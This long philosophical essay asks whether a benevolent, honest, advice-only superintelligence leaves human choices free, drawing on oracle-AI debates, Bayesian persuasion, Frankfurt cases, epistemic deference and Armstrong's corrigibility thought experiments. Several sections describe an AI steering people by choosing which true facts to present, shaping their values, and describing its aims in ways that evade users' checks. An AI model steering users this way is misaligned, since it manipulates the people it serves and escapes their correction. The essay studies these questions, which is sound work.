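# Whether advice from a vastly smarter, benevolent AI leaves human choices free

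## The scenario and what "free" could mean

An advice-only superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains but can affect the world only by talking to people. It answers their questions but doesn't move money, run machines or give binding orders, so any action that follows is taken by a person. Writers on AI safety have discussed such systems for well over a decade, usually under the name "oracle", and have mostly asked whether the restriction would protect people from a system with bad aims.

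Even with good aims, such a system (hereafter "the advisor") could predict how each listener would respond to anything it might say and choose its words accordingly. Those words may then determine what people do, making it unclear in what sense they chose. Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is an early fictional example, in which advisory machines quietly run the world economy and hide their intentions so that nobody will resist.

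### Where the idea comes from

The usual division of superintelligent systems into four types comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*, an oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range. A tool is a system that its designers did not build to pursue goals. On a small scale, a pocket calculator is an oracle for arithmetic, and one reader of the guide proposed industrial robots as genies and self-driving cars as sovereigns.

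Bostrom thought the four types could ultimately bring about much the same things, since each could more or less emulate the others. For example, an oracle can supply the blueprint for whatever a genie would have built, and people can then build it. The types differ in how humans keep control. With an oracle, people keep control by deciding whether to act on its answer.

Much of the early optimism rested on that gap. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tools in a 2012 essay that *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs* quotes at length. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings or drive another way. In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity. An agent then executes that action, whereas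 a tool displays a summary of the calculation for a person to use or discard. He argued that as long as programmers can keep the two steps apart, there is no reason to expect trickery from the tool, because it isn't trying to get the user to do anything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had already met the simpler form of the proposal many times: "Why not just have the AI answer questions, instead of trying to do anything?" In *Dreams of Friendliness* he objected that producing superintelligent answers takes very powerful optimization, because the system has to gather the right information and then find a good answer among all the possible ones. His *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* addressed the Google Maps comparison and argued, among other things, that a tool that avoids catastrophe is hard to specify formally.

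That exchange was about danger, but a passing remark by a commenter on *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs* may matter more for the question of freedom. The commenter pointed out that some questions have no simple, straight answer, and that the choice of what to say in reply will have significant effects on the world. An oracle facing such a question is "moonlighting as a sovereign". Whether to leave one's profession is a question of this kind, though the best route to the airport probably is not.

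Some people still hope that a system which only answers questions will leave humans in charge. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", whose only actions would be to compute probabilistic answers to questions. The word "oracle" can cover both a system that honestly predicts what people will do and what will follow, including the effects of its own answers, and a system that makes predictions in order to bring about some outcome. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) separates the two and aims only for honest prediction. It calls its system disinterested because the training is meant to give it no stake in which outcomes its answers produce. The advisor in this scenario does have a stake, because it wishes people well.

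### What the scenario assumes

The advisor is benevolent, meaning that it aims at the good of the people it advises, though its idea of their good may differ from their own. It is honest, so it never says anything it believes is false and never uses true statements to mislead. It makes far better predictions than any human about the world and the person asking. It has no power to act, so it cannot punish anyone who ignores it.

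An honest advisor can still influence a choice through what it says first. Suppose a 45-year-old schoolteacher asks whether she should leave teaching and retrain as an electrician. She would earn less for three years, lose part of her pension and miss her pupils, but she has dreaded Sunday evenings for as long as she can remember. Suppose also that she will stay if the advisor opens with the pension, leave if it opens with her dread of Sunday evenings, and put the matter off for a year if it opens by asking her to describe a good day at work. The advisor can include all the facts in every version, but it has to start somewhere. A human friend would also have to choose an opening but would mostly be guessing at its effect, whereas the advisor knows what she will do in each case.

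*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes how this works in much weaker systems. An AI can produce many candidate replies and select the most persuasive, much as a politician might choose the speechwriter's draft most likely to move the audience. In this report, steering means choosing what to say by its predicted effect on what the listener will do. It does not require saying anything false. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs* extended Karnofsky's example by imagining a route service that recommends different roads to different drivers to prevent jams. Each driver could get a perfectly good route and be free to turn off it, but traffic as a whole would still go roughly where the service's optimization sent it.

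The advisor's kindness determines what it tries to achieve, but leaves open who made the decision. Suppose the teacher would be happier as an electrician, and the advisor picks the opening sentence that leads her to become one. She is better off, but her later happiness does not show whether leaving teaching was her own choice.

Benevolence arguably makes the problem harder to avoid. Unlike a disinterested predictor, a benevolent advisor has strong reason to choose among true answers by their consequences. Once it foresees that one opening leads to ten years of regret, using that opening anyway would look like negligence. Nor can the advisor plead ignorance. Burtell and Woodside worried that well-meaning people would deploy persuasive AI and succeed without fully understanding the effects, but this advisor is assumed to understand them very well.

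One recent formal treatment keeps the two matters in separate columns. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who follows an AI's advice some fraction of the time, and defines an index of how much that person has lost compared with having no advisor at all. In words, the index is

loss = displacement + lost guarantee − benevolence credit.

Displacement is the harm that earlier advice has already done to the person's prospects by changing their situation. The lost guarantee is the value they could once have secured by their own choices even if the advisor's messages turned against them, but no longer can. The credit is the value of the help the advisor actually gives. In a made-up example, a person with no displacement, a lost guarantee of 40 units and a credit of 50 comes out 10 units ahead, but they have still lost the 40 units of guaranteed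 value. Whether that person has lost any freedom depends on what "freedom" means.

### Four senses of a free choice

The teacher's question is ordinary. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a random sample of a million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from March and April 2026. It identified roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, and about 26% of those concerned work and career. Anthropic could not tell from the transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind. In the scenario, the advisor knows before it speaks whether its advice will change the teacher's mind.

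On the least demanding reading of "free", the teacher chooses freely if her options stay open. The school will keep her if she wants to stay, the college will take her if she applies, and nothing happens to her if she ends the conversation and never raises the subject again. Predicting her choice doesn't remove any of these options, just as a friend who knows she will order the fish doesn't take the lamb off the menu. Because the advisor cannot act, the scenario almost guarantees by definition that her options stay open. But other people take advice too, and if the advisor has persuaded the local college to drop its evening course, somebody else's decision has narrowed her options. Advice she followed years ago may also have left her with less to choose from now, which Oberman's displacement term covers.

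Someone who cares more about her reasons than about her options will ask whether the choice expresses her own values. It does if she leaves because she has wanted to work with her hands for years and the advisor helped her notice. It does not if she leaves because a well-placed phrase about wasted time swayed her on a bad evening, and she would disown that reason in the morning. The answer is less clear if she wants both security and a craft and has never had to rank them. One honest conversation would lead her to put security first, another the craft, and she would stand by either ranking afterwards. Either way she acts on her own values, but the advisor's choice of conversation determines which one comes first. Oberman's model excludes changes in what a person wants, leaving them for future work, so the index above does not help here.

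Freedom can also mean that nobody holds unchecked power over the choice. On this reading the teacher's actual decision hardly matters. What counts is whether anyone can inspect how the advisor picks its words, contest the result, or switch it off. Imagine that it gives her a scrupulously neutral answer and she decides exactly as she would have done alone. If it could have turned her either way, and nobody could have stopped it, she was still subject to its power. Political philosophers call that condition domination, and the republican tradition defines freedom as its absence. Oberman builds the idea into the mathematics, citing the republican philosopher Philip Pettit. A person's power is the best result they can guarantee when the advisor sends the worst messages available to it, whether or not it ever would:

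guaranteed value = max over the person's plans of min over the advisor's messages.

The advisor's good intentions appear nowhere in that expression. They enter the accounts only through the separate credit for help.

The remaining sense is whether the teacher can, in practice, judge the advice and reject it if it is wrong for her, which takes more than being able to close the window. She would need to follow the argument for retraining well enough to find a fault in it, have somewhere else to check it, and keep some confidence in her own view when the two conflict. These conditions are not always met even today. Only 22% of the people in Anthropic's study mentioned seeking support elsewhere, and some told Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. A much smarter advisor makes rejecting advice harder, because when she disagrees with a source that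 is reliably more likely to be right than she is, the sensible conclusion may be that the mistake is hers. Oberman also points out that being free to ignore advice is a property of a single exchange, while people may consult an advisor for years.

A person can easily be free in one of these senses but not in another. A colleague who rejects the same advice out of pique and stays in a job she hates has successfully refused it, but she has acted against her own values. The teacher might act entirely on her own values and still depend on a system that nobody can correct. An argument that she is free in one sense therefore doesn't show that she is free in the others, and much of the disagreement about advice-only AI comes from people answering different questions.

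If people stay free because they can weigh or refuse the advice, then freedom requires open options and the practical ability to reject what the AI recommends. On the view that accurate prediction turns advice into control, open options are not enough, and it matters whether the person's own values or the advisor's choice of words settled the outcome. On the republican view, freedom requires the absence of unchecked power. On the view that everything depends on how the advice persuades, freedom requires that people act on their own values and use their own judgement when they decide.

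## The view that people stay free because they can weigh or refuse the advice

On this view, the schoolteacher who asks whether to retrain as an electrician is at least as free after the conversation as she was before it. She wanted help, the advisor told her true things, and she could have ignored the advice. People describe talking to a well-informed friend in much the same way, and defenders of the view doubt that the description should change just because the advisor is extremely clever.

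### Better information and one's own ends

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) attributes to Thomas Hobbes the idea that a person is free when he finds "no stop" in doing what he has the will to do. Ignorance can be such a stop. Suppose the teacher wants to learn a trade but believes she would have to resign to train for it, and doesn't know that the local college runs the course on two evenings a week. Nobody would prevent her from enrolling, but that freedom is of little use to her until she hears about the course. Advice removes such obstacles, and an advisor that knows more can remove more of them.

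In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber applies this view to whole populations. He imagines that everyone has a trusted AI advisor with reliable methods of finding the truth, and that people can also trust the reasoning of one another's advisors. If runaway AI development were dangerous, everyone would learn this and know that everyone else had learned it too. A large majority could then act together to secure an interest that none of them could have secured alone. Goldhaber warns that people would lose this trust if a developer wrote the desired conclusion in advance. He also has in mind advisors that are wise but not superhuman, and one of his doubts is that they could gradually disempower human decision-makers. His argument gives good reason to think that advice can expand what people are able to do, but it offers less support when the advisor is far more capable than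 they are.

### Why a predictable choice can still be free

If the advisor knows what the teacher will do before she does, her deliberation can look like a formality. The worry resembles an older one about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. In its simplest form the older argument has two premises:

1. A person acts freely only if she could have done otherwise.
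2. If determinism is true, nobody can do otherwise than she does.

It follows that if determinism is true, nobody acts freely. Compatibilists, who think free will can exist in a deterministic world, have to reject one of the premises.

David Hume and later A. J. Ayer disputed the second. They held that "she could have stayed" means only that she would have stayed if she had wanted to, which may be true even if the past fixed what she wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that this analysis failed, and gives the example of Danielle, a girl who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily takes the black one. She would have taken the blond puppy if she had wanted it, but she could not have wanted it, so it was hardly available to her. The example is a problem for anyone defending the advisor,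 because if the advisor's opening sentence ensured that the teacher would not want to stay, the fact that she would have stayed if she had wanted to is not enough to show that she could have.

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, instead attacked the counterpart of the first premise for moral responsibility. He started with a case in which Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones forgets his decision and acts out of terror, the threat excuses him. But if he acts on his original decision, he seems just as responsible as if there had been no threat, even if he would otherwise have given in to it.

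A critic could say that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty, so Frankfurt changed the case. A man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will use a potion, hypnosis or direct interference in Jones's brain to make him do it. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but that played no part in why he acted, and it would be strange to excuse him because of it. Frankfurt proposed a narrower principle that a person is not responsible for an action if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

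Frankfurt points out in a footnote that Black can be a machine. In another footnote, he suggests that Black might predict Jones's choice from a facial twitch that has always appeared when Jones was about to choose one option and never when he was about to choose the other. Anyone who has noticed the twitch can predict the choice without influencing it. By the same reasoning, an advisor that silently watched the teacher decide, and would have spoken only if she were about to go wrong, would not make her less free by predicting her choice.

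Once the advisor speaks, its words help explain what the teacher does, so the silent Black is no longer a good model. The defender can still appeal to Frankfurt's principle. In his view, a person who acts partly because circumstances left him no alternative may still be responsible if he also acts because it is what he really wants to do. The teacher seems to fit that description if she hears a good reason, agrees with it and acts on it.

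It is uncertain how much Frankfurt's argument shows about freedom. He was writing about responsibility, which may not need everything that freedom needs. He also conceded that it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own or because Black intervenes, and some philosophers think this slight alternative is what keeps Jones responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear winner in that dispute. Frankfurt's argument does seem to show that foreknowledge alone is harmless, but not that choosing words for their foreseen effect is harmless. Derk Pereboom's cases, in which people are manipulated through their own reasons, challenge that further claim.

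### Deferring as an exercise of autonomy

The teacher might adopt the advice without weighing it, simply because the advisor is in a better position to know. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) recounts the political philosopher Robert Wolff's view that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. If Wolff was right, the teacher stops governing herself when she adopts advice in this way.

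The best-known answer comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify subjecting one's will to that of another. Under his "service conception", roughly, an authority is legitimate for someone if she will act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by trying to work out for herself what those reasons require. A diver who follows a decompression table still aims to surface safely, and the table is a better guide to doing so than how she feels.

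Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, extends this from action to belief. She offers two tests for when a person should believe something on another's authority. The first is whether she conscientiously judges that doing so is more likely to give her the truth than working it out herself. The second is whether the resulting belief is more likely to survive her own later reflection. The second test matters more for freedom because it keeps the person's own reflection as the standard the authority has to meet. Zagzebski concludes that self-government requires believing on authority and that such belief follows from autonomy. She accepts that a satellite navigation system can be an authority in this sense, but thinks trust between persons adds something it lacks.

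Both philosophers hold that an authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons on the question rather than being added to them. They call this pre-emption. If a dermatologist says that a mole is harmless, then on this view the patient should not count their own hunch that it looks nasty as even slight evidence against the diagnosis.

Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference, in *Superintelligence*, holds that people should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs would be more likely than ours to be true on most topics. He meant this to cover values as well as facts, since people may not know what they truly want or what is in their interest. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) calls the general form of this position "AI preemptionism", the view that when an AI system is a recognized authority in some domain, its output should replace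 the user's own reasons for or against a claim.

According to this argument, the teacher wants the choice that best serves her own aims. The advisor is more likely than she is to identify that choice, and she has good evidence of this. Mixing her own judgment with the advisor's would make the result less accurate, so she serves her aims best by adopting its answer. Because she defers for her own reasons, deferring is itself an autonomous act.

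### What mixing in a weaker judgement costs

The claim about mixing sounds wrong to many people because they expect two judgments to be better than one. Suppose the teacher and the advisor each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The advisor is right 95% of the time and the teacher 70%, and their errors are independent.

| | Teacher right | Teacher wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor right | 665 | 285 |
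| Advisor wrong | 35 | 15 |

If she always adopts the advisor's answer, she gets 950 right. Suppose she wants to keep some independence, so she sticks to her own answer in one disagreement out of five, picked more or less at random. She then gets the 665 on which both are right, 228 of the 285 on which only the advisor is right, and 7 of the 35 on which only she is right. That makes 900 right, and doubles her errors from 50 to 100.

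Only the disagreements matter here. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) defines a family of combination rules that return the shared answer whenever human and machine agree, so two such rules can differ only where the parties disagree. In the example there are 320 disagreements, and the teacher is right in about 11% of them. She should overrule the advisor only when she has grounds to think she is more reliable than it is on that particular question. This is essentially the "track-record" argument for pre-emption, which Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, quotes from Raz. It holds that I can bring my performance up to the authority's level only if I let its judgement replace mine entirely.

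Experiments with today's much weaker systems mostly suggest that people who weigh the advice of a better-performing AI do worse than the AI would alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems worked on tasks together. The combinations did better than people alone, but where the AI outperformed people, the combinations did worse than the AI alone by about half a standard deviation. In a lie-detection experiment, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the predictions of a 90%-accurate model scored 76%, but would have scored about 89% by copying it.

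A weaker judge can still improve on a stronger one, provided that somebody can pick out the questions on which the weaker judge is better. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters were less accurate overall than an AI at judging whether statements were factually correct. But when the humans were given only the items on which the AI's confidence was low, they got 71.3% right against the AI's 60.5%. Using their answers for those items raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. With a superintelligent advisor, there may be very few such questions, and the advisor would probably be better than the teacher at picking them out.

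The philosopher Arnon Keren found a different gap in the track-record argument. A person who disagrees with an authority can also suspend judgement, which at least avoids believing something false. Zagzebski answered that the authority can also say the matter is inconclusive, in which case the follower should withhold belief too. She allowed that someone who cares more about avoiding error than about finding the truth may reasonably withhold belief more often. The teacher can't suspend judgement for long, because putting off the decision means she stays in teaching.

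### Objections to full replacement

Authorities can overlook things. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight that passed one landmark at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed, unable to tell whether the instructor had considered his calculations and rejected them or had never thought about them.

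Lange argues that AI makes this problem worse. Because the system is so often right and its workings are opaque, users will assume that it has taken their reasons into account. His second objection is that users may get stuck deferring to a bad system. People can sometimes recognize a bad human authority by its hesitations and contradictions, but an AI system may show no such signs, and it may also shape what its users see and read. Third, he argues that users who defer to a system that gives only a verdict give up the grounds for their belief without getting any others. His example is a doctor who sets aside her own medical reasoning for a diagnosis she cannot reconstruct.

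The advisor in the scenario can explain its advice, so the complaint about bare verdicts mostly doesn't apply, at least where the explanation is short enough for a human to follow. It is also honest and would admit its doubts. The worry about getting stuck is harder to answer. Raz's theory requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate, a condition that Placani examines critically in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The teacher can check the advisor's record on train times and tax rules, but can't easily check its record on whether people should leave their professions, because nobody sees how the other life would have gone.

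Lange proposes instead that users treat the AI's output as one reason among others. The user should defer by default, but withhold or revisit that deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Lange expects this to keep experts in practice and give human oversight a purpose. He also thinks few current systems meet the conditions for deference at all.

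The four exceptions would seldom seem to apply to a superintelligence. By assumption, it is competent in virtually every domain and rarely errs, and only another superintelligence could be a comparably reliable authority. The remaining exception is for reasons the advisor has missed. For example, the teacher may not have mentioned that she has started to enjoy her youngest class. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the value of human input likewise depends heavily on how much the person's information overlaps with the machine's. But if the advisor lacks a fact, the sensible response is to supply it and ask again, as Lange himself suggests. The teacher's knowledge then improves the advice instead of being weighed against it. In this scenario, someone who followed Lange's view would act in nearly the same way as someone who followed the view he rejects.

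Jäger's objection seems to me deeper, and it does not depend on the authority being wrong. Good teachers want pupils to see which of their own reasons were sound and how they fit together, not to swap those reasons for a conclusion they were given. He calls someone who helps in this way a Socratic authority. Zagzebski concedes part of the point, since she thinks that moral understanding, unlike moral belief, cannot come from testimony. An advisor that worked this way would help the teacher understand her own situation and might never give a verdict.

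### Heeding, and the right to get things wrong

Epistemic heed is a compromise between thinking for oneself and deferring. A person should use her own reason as much as possible while paying careful attention to what the superintelligence thinks. She first forms her own judgement, then tries to understand the advisor's view and the evidence behind it. If the two views differ, she treats the difference as a probable sign of her own mistake and a chance to learn from it. Where the advisor is clearly superior, she will tend to go along with it.

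One objection is that weighing the advice wastes effort, because if the advisor is right, working through the problem first doesn't make its answer any more correct. Supporters reply that weighing advice exercises one's judgement, much as people who own cars still walk for their health. The idea comes from Aristotle, who held that living well consists partly in using one's reason, and that practical wisdom, the ability to judge well in particular situations, grows only with practice. This is a good reason to weigh advice, but it concerns people's judgement rather than their freedom. A teacher who works through her career decision and then follows the advisor anyway has kept her judgement in practice, but she has not obviously had more say over her career than a neighbour who skipped to the answer.

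The stronger challenge to deference is that people are entitled to make their own mistakes. In late 2024, a joke on the social network X described schoolboys who "live by the Claude and die by the Claude", asking Anthropic's assistant what to do at every turn. Hundreds of people then adopted the pose online. There is a serious case for living that way, because people neglect large numbers and distant futures, fail to coordinate, and by their own standards eat too much and pick the wrong partners. If an AI can do better on all of this, insisting on one's own judgement starts to seem vain.

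Critics answer that this treats a life as a set of outcomes, when much of its value comes from the person having shaped it. People develop judgement and discover what they are good at by choosing, failing and trying again. An adolescent who makes poor decisions gains judgement that no one else could give them, though at the risk of real loss. Some choices also express loyalty. A daughter who visits her father because a system ranked the visit first does something slightly different from one who goes without being advised to. If the advice also shapes what people want, their later satisfaction is poor evidence that it served them well.

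The argument that mistakes have value is persuasive for some choices and weak for others. Misreading a drug label, for example, rarely helps anyone grow as a person. The argument is also a weaker objection to a benevolent advisor than it seems, because such an advisor could take the value of mistakes into account. It might tell the teacher that it would rather not give a verdict, and let her find out for herself. But it would then know which mistakes it was letting her make, and mistakes the advisor has reviewed and approved may not be quite what the critics wanted to protect.

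### Weighing advice that is almost never wrong

Suppose now that the advisor is right 99.9% of the time and the teacher still 70%. In a million questions, only the advisor will be right on 299,700 and only the teacher on 700. When they disagree, she is right about once in 430 times. If she weighs the two opinions correctly, she will side with the advisor every time unless she has a special reason to trust herself on that question. Her own view still affects how confident she should be, but it almost never affects what she does. A sceptic will say that she isn't meaningfully weighing her own view if it never changes the result, and that being free to refuse the advice only allows her to make mistakes.

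Defenders can reasonably answer that people accept a calculator's result every time they check a sum, and nobody thinks the calculator controls their finances. They can say the teacher stays free because she follows the advice on seeing that it is reliable, and would stop if it began to fail. Frankfurt's example of Jones shows that a choice can be a person's own even when no other outcome was possible. On this account, weighing advice means staying ready to respond to reasons, and a person can do that even if she rarely refuses.

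The answer works best when the advice depends on facts, such as what electricians earn or how the teacher would feel after a year on building sites. It works less well if she has never decided whether security matters more to her than a craft. Until she decides, there is no correct answer for the advisor to know, so the 99.9% figure doesn't apply and she can't defer to the advisor's superior knowledge. If she talks it over with the advisor, it helps form the standard by which she will later judge its advice.

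## The view that accurate prediction turns advice into control

On this view, the advisor controls the schoolteacher even if she weighs what she hears, because it has already predicted what she will decide. If it knows that she will leave teaching after one honest way of opening the conversation and stay after another, it decides her career when it chooses how to begin. The forum post *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* describes a future in which this is true of everyone, and only a "faint illusory glimmer of human choice" remains.

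### The selection argument

The reasoning has six steps.

1. For every message the advisor could send, and for silence, it knows what the listener would then choose.
2. At least two of these lead to different choices.
3. The advisor has to send one of the messages or stay silent.
4. Whatever it does, it therefore knowingly picks one of the listener's possible choices over another.
5. Anyone who knowingly picks which choice a person makes controls that choice.
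6. So the advisor controls the listener's choice.

Silence is no escape, because the advisor also knows what she will do if it says nothing.

Step 2 limits the argument's scope. If the teacher would leave whatever the advisor said, the advisor can't choose whether the teacher stays or leaves. According to the argument, the advisor's control grows with the number of choices it could bring about by honest means.

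Honesty rules out fewer of them than one might expect. Suppose that 20 true facts bear on the teacher's decision and she can absorb three. The number of different briefings is

(20 × 19 × 18) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1,140,

and every statement in every one of them is true. Suppose also that 12 of the facts favour staying and 8 favour leaving, that they all matter equally, and that she goes with the majority of the three she hears. Then 748 briefings lead her to stay and 392 lead her to leave. An advisor that drew the facts out of a hat would send her out of teaching about a third of the time. An advisor that picks them can have either result whenever it likes.

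The obvious remedy is a representative briefing, with two facts for staying and one for leaving. An advisor that never misleads with true statements would presumably give one, and she would stay. But the remedy is this simple only because the example gives every fact equal weight. A smaller pension probably matters more to her than a longer drive to work, and nobody can tell which three facts are representative without knowing how much each matters to her.

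Step 1 looks like the weak point because it requires perfect foresight. Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that nobody inside a universe like ours could have it, even if determinism is true. In their example, someone starts a chain of 5,000 dominoes, timed to switch on a "Happy New Year" sign after 500 seconds. A solar flare leaves the sun just as the first domino falls, and its radiation disables the switch just before the last domino hits it. Nothing travels faster than light, so the person could not have known about the flare when pushing the first domino.

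This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could have known at the teacher's birth what she would do at 45, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an advisor could foresee the next twenty minutes. Deery and Nahmias accept that some near-future predictions might succeed, and that a manipulator who watches and adjusts along the way could still secure an outcome. The prediction need not be perfect. If she leaves nine times in ten after one opening and one time in ten after another, the advisor's choice of opening shifts her chance of leaving by 80 percentage points, which is a great deal of influence, though "control" is a slightly strong word for it.

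The teacher might also use the advice to form a plan of her own. A driver advised to turn off may infer that there is a jam ahead and take a third road that nobody mentioned. Oberman's model leaves out this kind of response, since its listeners either follow the message or do what they would have done anyway. But the selection argument still applies to the teacher, because a good enough predictor will have foreseen her plan.

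### How far a rational listener can be moved

The listener in the briefing example somewhat naively accepts three facts without asking why the advisor chose those three. A better test would use a listener who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the advisor decides what to tell her.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) give the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and chooses what investigation to run, but has to report the full result. Their numbers also work for an example about advice. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a new trade would suit her, and will take it up if that probability reaches 0.5. Her advisor wants her to take up the trade whether or not it suits her. The advisor can design an aptitude test, but must tell her how the test works and report her result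 truthfully.

If the test reveals everything, she accepts 30% of the time. The advisor can do better with a more lenient test, which passes everyone the trade would suit and also passes 3 in 7 of the people it would not. Out of 100 people like her:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trade would suit | 30 | 0 |
| Trade would not suit | 30 | 40 |

Of the 60 who pass, half are suited to the trade. A pass therefore raises her probability of being suited to 0.5, and she accepts because, in the model, she breaks ties in the advisor's favour. The acceptance rate has doubled to 60%, although she made no mistake and knew that the advisor had designed the test to maximise acceptances.

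No test can beat 60%. A rational listener's beliefs after the test, averaged over all the results she might get, must equal the belief she started with. If they didn't, she could expect in advance to become more confident, and she ought to be more confident already. Let *q* be the share of cases in which she ends up at 0.5 or above. Her belief in the remaining cases can't go below zero, so the average is at least 0.5*q*. It has to equal 0.3, which means

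0.5*q* ≤ 0.3, and so *q* ≤ 0.6.

The lenient test reaches this limit because everyone who fails becomes certain that the trade is wrong for them: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The ceiling is the starting probability divided by the probability at which she acts, so she could protect herself by demanding more certainty. If she insisted on being 90% sure, the ceiling would fall to 0.3/0.9, or about 33%, barely more than under full disclosure. A listener who acts on a bare balance of probabilities is much easier to exploit, and the advice doesn't help such listeners choose correctly more often. With no test, everyone would refuse, and 70 people in 100 would choose correctly. With the lenient test, 30 correctly accept and 40 correctly refuse, which is also 70.

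This result supports the selection argument by showing that somebody who chooses the information can double the acceptance rate even when listeners are rational and fully understand the method. It also weakens the argument, because listeners' rationality and understanding limit that influence. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a persuader who cannot commit to a rule in advance can gain no more than one who can. An advisor can exceed the limit only if listeners misunderstand how it chooses what to say or reason badly about it, and real people often do both.

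The advisor in the scenario is benevolent, however, so it presumably wants her to take up the trade only if it suits her. The lenient test would then be a mistake, because it leads 30 people in 100 into the wrong job. Full disclosure gets all 100 decisions right, so the advisor can't do better by withholding information. Full disclosure can be the best policy even when the two sides' aims differ somewhat. In another of the paper's examples, a lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted mix of what is best for society and a fixed favourite of his own. If society's interest has more than half the weight, he does best to fund a study that reveals everything.

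Some disagreements also disappear once both sides know the facts. If the advisor thinks a 0.3 chance is good enough to try the trade and the teacher wants 0.5, they disagree only while they are uncertain. The advisor has a motive to steer her only if they would still disagree when both knew all the facts. The scenario allows such a disagreement. For example, the advisor may think security should matter more to her than she thinks it should.

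Full disclosure also depends on her being able to take everything in. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) model a well-intentioned adviser whose listener must make an effort to process information. The adviser cares how good her decision is but not how much effort it takes. Telling her everything is always best only if the decision involves a single issue. If there are several, the adviser may do better to hold some information back so that she attends to the rest. Their follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management*, finds that the best messages can downplay or exaggerate, depending on how much effort attention takes. So even a well-intentioned adviser may have to choose what to tell her. If the adviser hands over all 20 facts at once, the ones she takes in will depend on how tired she gets.

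### When there is no shared aim to serve

The reassuring half of the persuasion result holds only if the listener already knows what she wants. *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) shows how much goes wrong when she doesn't.

In a thought experiment, the reader is valet to an ageing billionaire who is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks for the family photo albums. He won't have time to go through them all, so the valet could skew the will just by putting good or bad pictures of one grandnephew on top. A better valet would bring a representative selection, or ask the billionaire what criteria he wants to use and choose pictures relevant to them.

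The case gets harder if the billionaire says that he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. Should the valet coax him? If not, should the pictures still show which nephew flattered him? In another version, the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have done in his prime, but he is badly mistaken about what he was like then. The valet could try to serve him as he is, as he was, or as he thinks he was, and each might lead to a different will.

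In the second main case, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity. He has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and he asks the valet to teach him. The valet could emphasise low administrative costs, the suffering of animals, or the claims of people close to home. Each fits the billionaire's half-formed values, so an honest valet has no hidden answer to disclose. Whichever the valet emphasises will shape what the billionaire cares about afterwards. The instruction "Help him get what he wants" works for the will, at least in the simple version, but in the charity case it leaves nearly everything to the valet.

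Armstrong is pessimistic about relying on a list of techniques that an AI should not use, such as threats and slanted information. If the AI can convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable hour of conversation, it doesn't need those techniques. It would have to be judged by comparing where people end up with where they should end up, which requires somebody to first work out what people truly value.

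The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that a user can ask the AI what it is trying to achieve. If it says it is trying to get the user to value something, the user can tell it to stop. This would catch a good deal of steering by an honest system. Armstrong answered that the AI could say it was trying to help the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities, and that this wouldn't be a lie. Another commenter imagined an AI that openly offers to discuss whether Christiano's values are mistaken and answers all his questions honestly, but gives too much weight to certain kinds of moral argument. Christiano could end up with the wrong values without ever finding a problem.

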